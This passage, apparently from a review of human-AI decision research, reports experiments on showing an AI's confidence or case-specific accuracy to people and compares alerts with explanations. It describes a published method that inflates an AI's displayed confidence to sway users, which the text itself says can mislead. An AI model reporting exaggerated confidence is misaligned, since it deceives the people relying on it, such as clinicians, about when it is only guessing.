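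Learned rules are also less useful for unfamiliar cases, because the algorithm needs examples with known answers. It can find a weakness only after the AI and its users have handled enough cases of that kind. It might find that a deterioration model fails on patients with a particular heart condition, but it could not have warned a hospital about COVID-19 in advance.

### The AI's confidence and its accuracy on similar cases

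A designer can show how confident the AI is in each answer, as many of the experiments with language models did, instead of using an alert that is either on or off. Behzad and colleagues compared showing confidence with showing other information in their income task. They recruited 272 people, who practised on ten people's records and then judged 40 more, of which the AI got 32 right.

| What participants saw | Accuracy |
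|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer, and that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| The answer, with the AI's accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |
| The answer, with the AI's confidence | 82.5% |

The "similar people" were those whom the error-predicting decision tree had put in the same group. Participants who saw either the figure for similar people or the AI's confidence were significantly more accurate than people alone. Participants who saw only the AI's answer, or the answer and the AI's overall accuracy, were not. This suggests that information about the particular case is more useful than a single accuracy figure, but the groups with that information were 2 to 3 points more accurate than the group that saw the overall figure, and those differences could be due to chance. The researchers also collected the results for people alone in a separate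 batch, so the comparison with people alone was not fully randomised.

The gain did not come from catching more of the AI's errors. Behzad and colleagues had chosen the eight cases on which the AI was wrong so that its confidence and its accuracy on similar people were low for four and misleadingly high for the other four. Compared with people who saw only the AI's answer, participants who saw these figures followed its wrong answers less often when the figures were low and more often when they were high.

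| Figure shown with a wrong answer | Odds of following it, with confidence shown | Odds of following it, with accuracy on similar people shown |
|---|---|---|
| Low | × 0.61 | × 0.55 |
| High | × 2.79 | × 1.88 |

Suppose someone who saw only the AI's answers would follow 70% of its errors. If they also saw its confidence, they would follow about 59% of its low-confidence errors and about 87% of its high-confidence errors. Across all eight errors, neither kind of information significantly changed how often participants followed the AI. They did better because they accepted more of its correct answers.

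The researchers chose the equal split between low and high figures, so a real system's figures might mislead people more or less often. On unfamiliar cases, a system's confidence can stay high as its accuracy falls, so most of its figures could easily be misleading.

A designer who wants the highest average accuracy may have a reason to exaggerate the AI's confidence. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, started from the observation that people often give good advice too little weight. In tasks such as recognising sarcasm or the period of a painting, participants marked their answer on a sliding scale, saw the advice on the same scale, and could then move their marker. They moved it only 35% to 56% of the time, depending on the task, although they knew the advice was right about 80% of the time.

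The researchers trained a model to predict how people respond to advice and used it to choose how much confidence to display. If the AI's real confidence in its chosen answer is *p*, the displayed confidence is:

1 / (1 + e^−(*α* × ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + *β*))

With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0, people see the AI's actual confidence. Raising either number makes the AI look more confident. Vodrahalli and colleagues scored people's final answers on both accuracy and confidence. In tests on all four tasks, they found that exaggerating the AI's confidence improved those answers.

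But the adjustment can remove the information that makes confidence useful as an alert. With *β* = 1, the displayed figure is never below 73%, so a nurse could not tell from it when the AI was only guessing. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that exaggerated confidence can mislead users and do not recommend the method for practical use.

### Alerts and explanations on the same task

Few experiments test alerts and explanations on the same task. Participants in the four experiments in the table saw both, if displayed confidence counts as an alert. Only Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested an alert both with and without an explanation. None of the four experiments included clinicians or used a detector of unfamiliar cases that could make mistakes.

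| | Information about the case | Explanation | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* | Text pointing out unusual apartments | The model's workings | Both | The workings made people correct fewer of the model's errors, and the text removed this effect |
| Jain and colleagues | The AI's confidence | Quotations and reasoning | Both, but confidence appeared only with the full explanation | People with the full explanation did worse than people alone when the verdict was wrong, with or without the confidence |
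| Bansal and colleagues | The AI's confidence | Highlighted words or written reasons | The explanation | Explanations added no significant accuracy |
| Mozannar and colleagues | Advice to use or ignore the AI | A box around the traffic light, or a one-sentence reason | The advice | On-screen advice added no significant accuracy |
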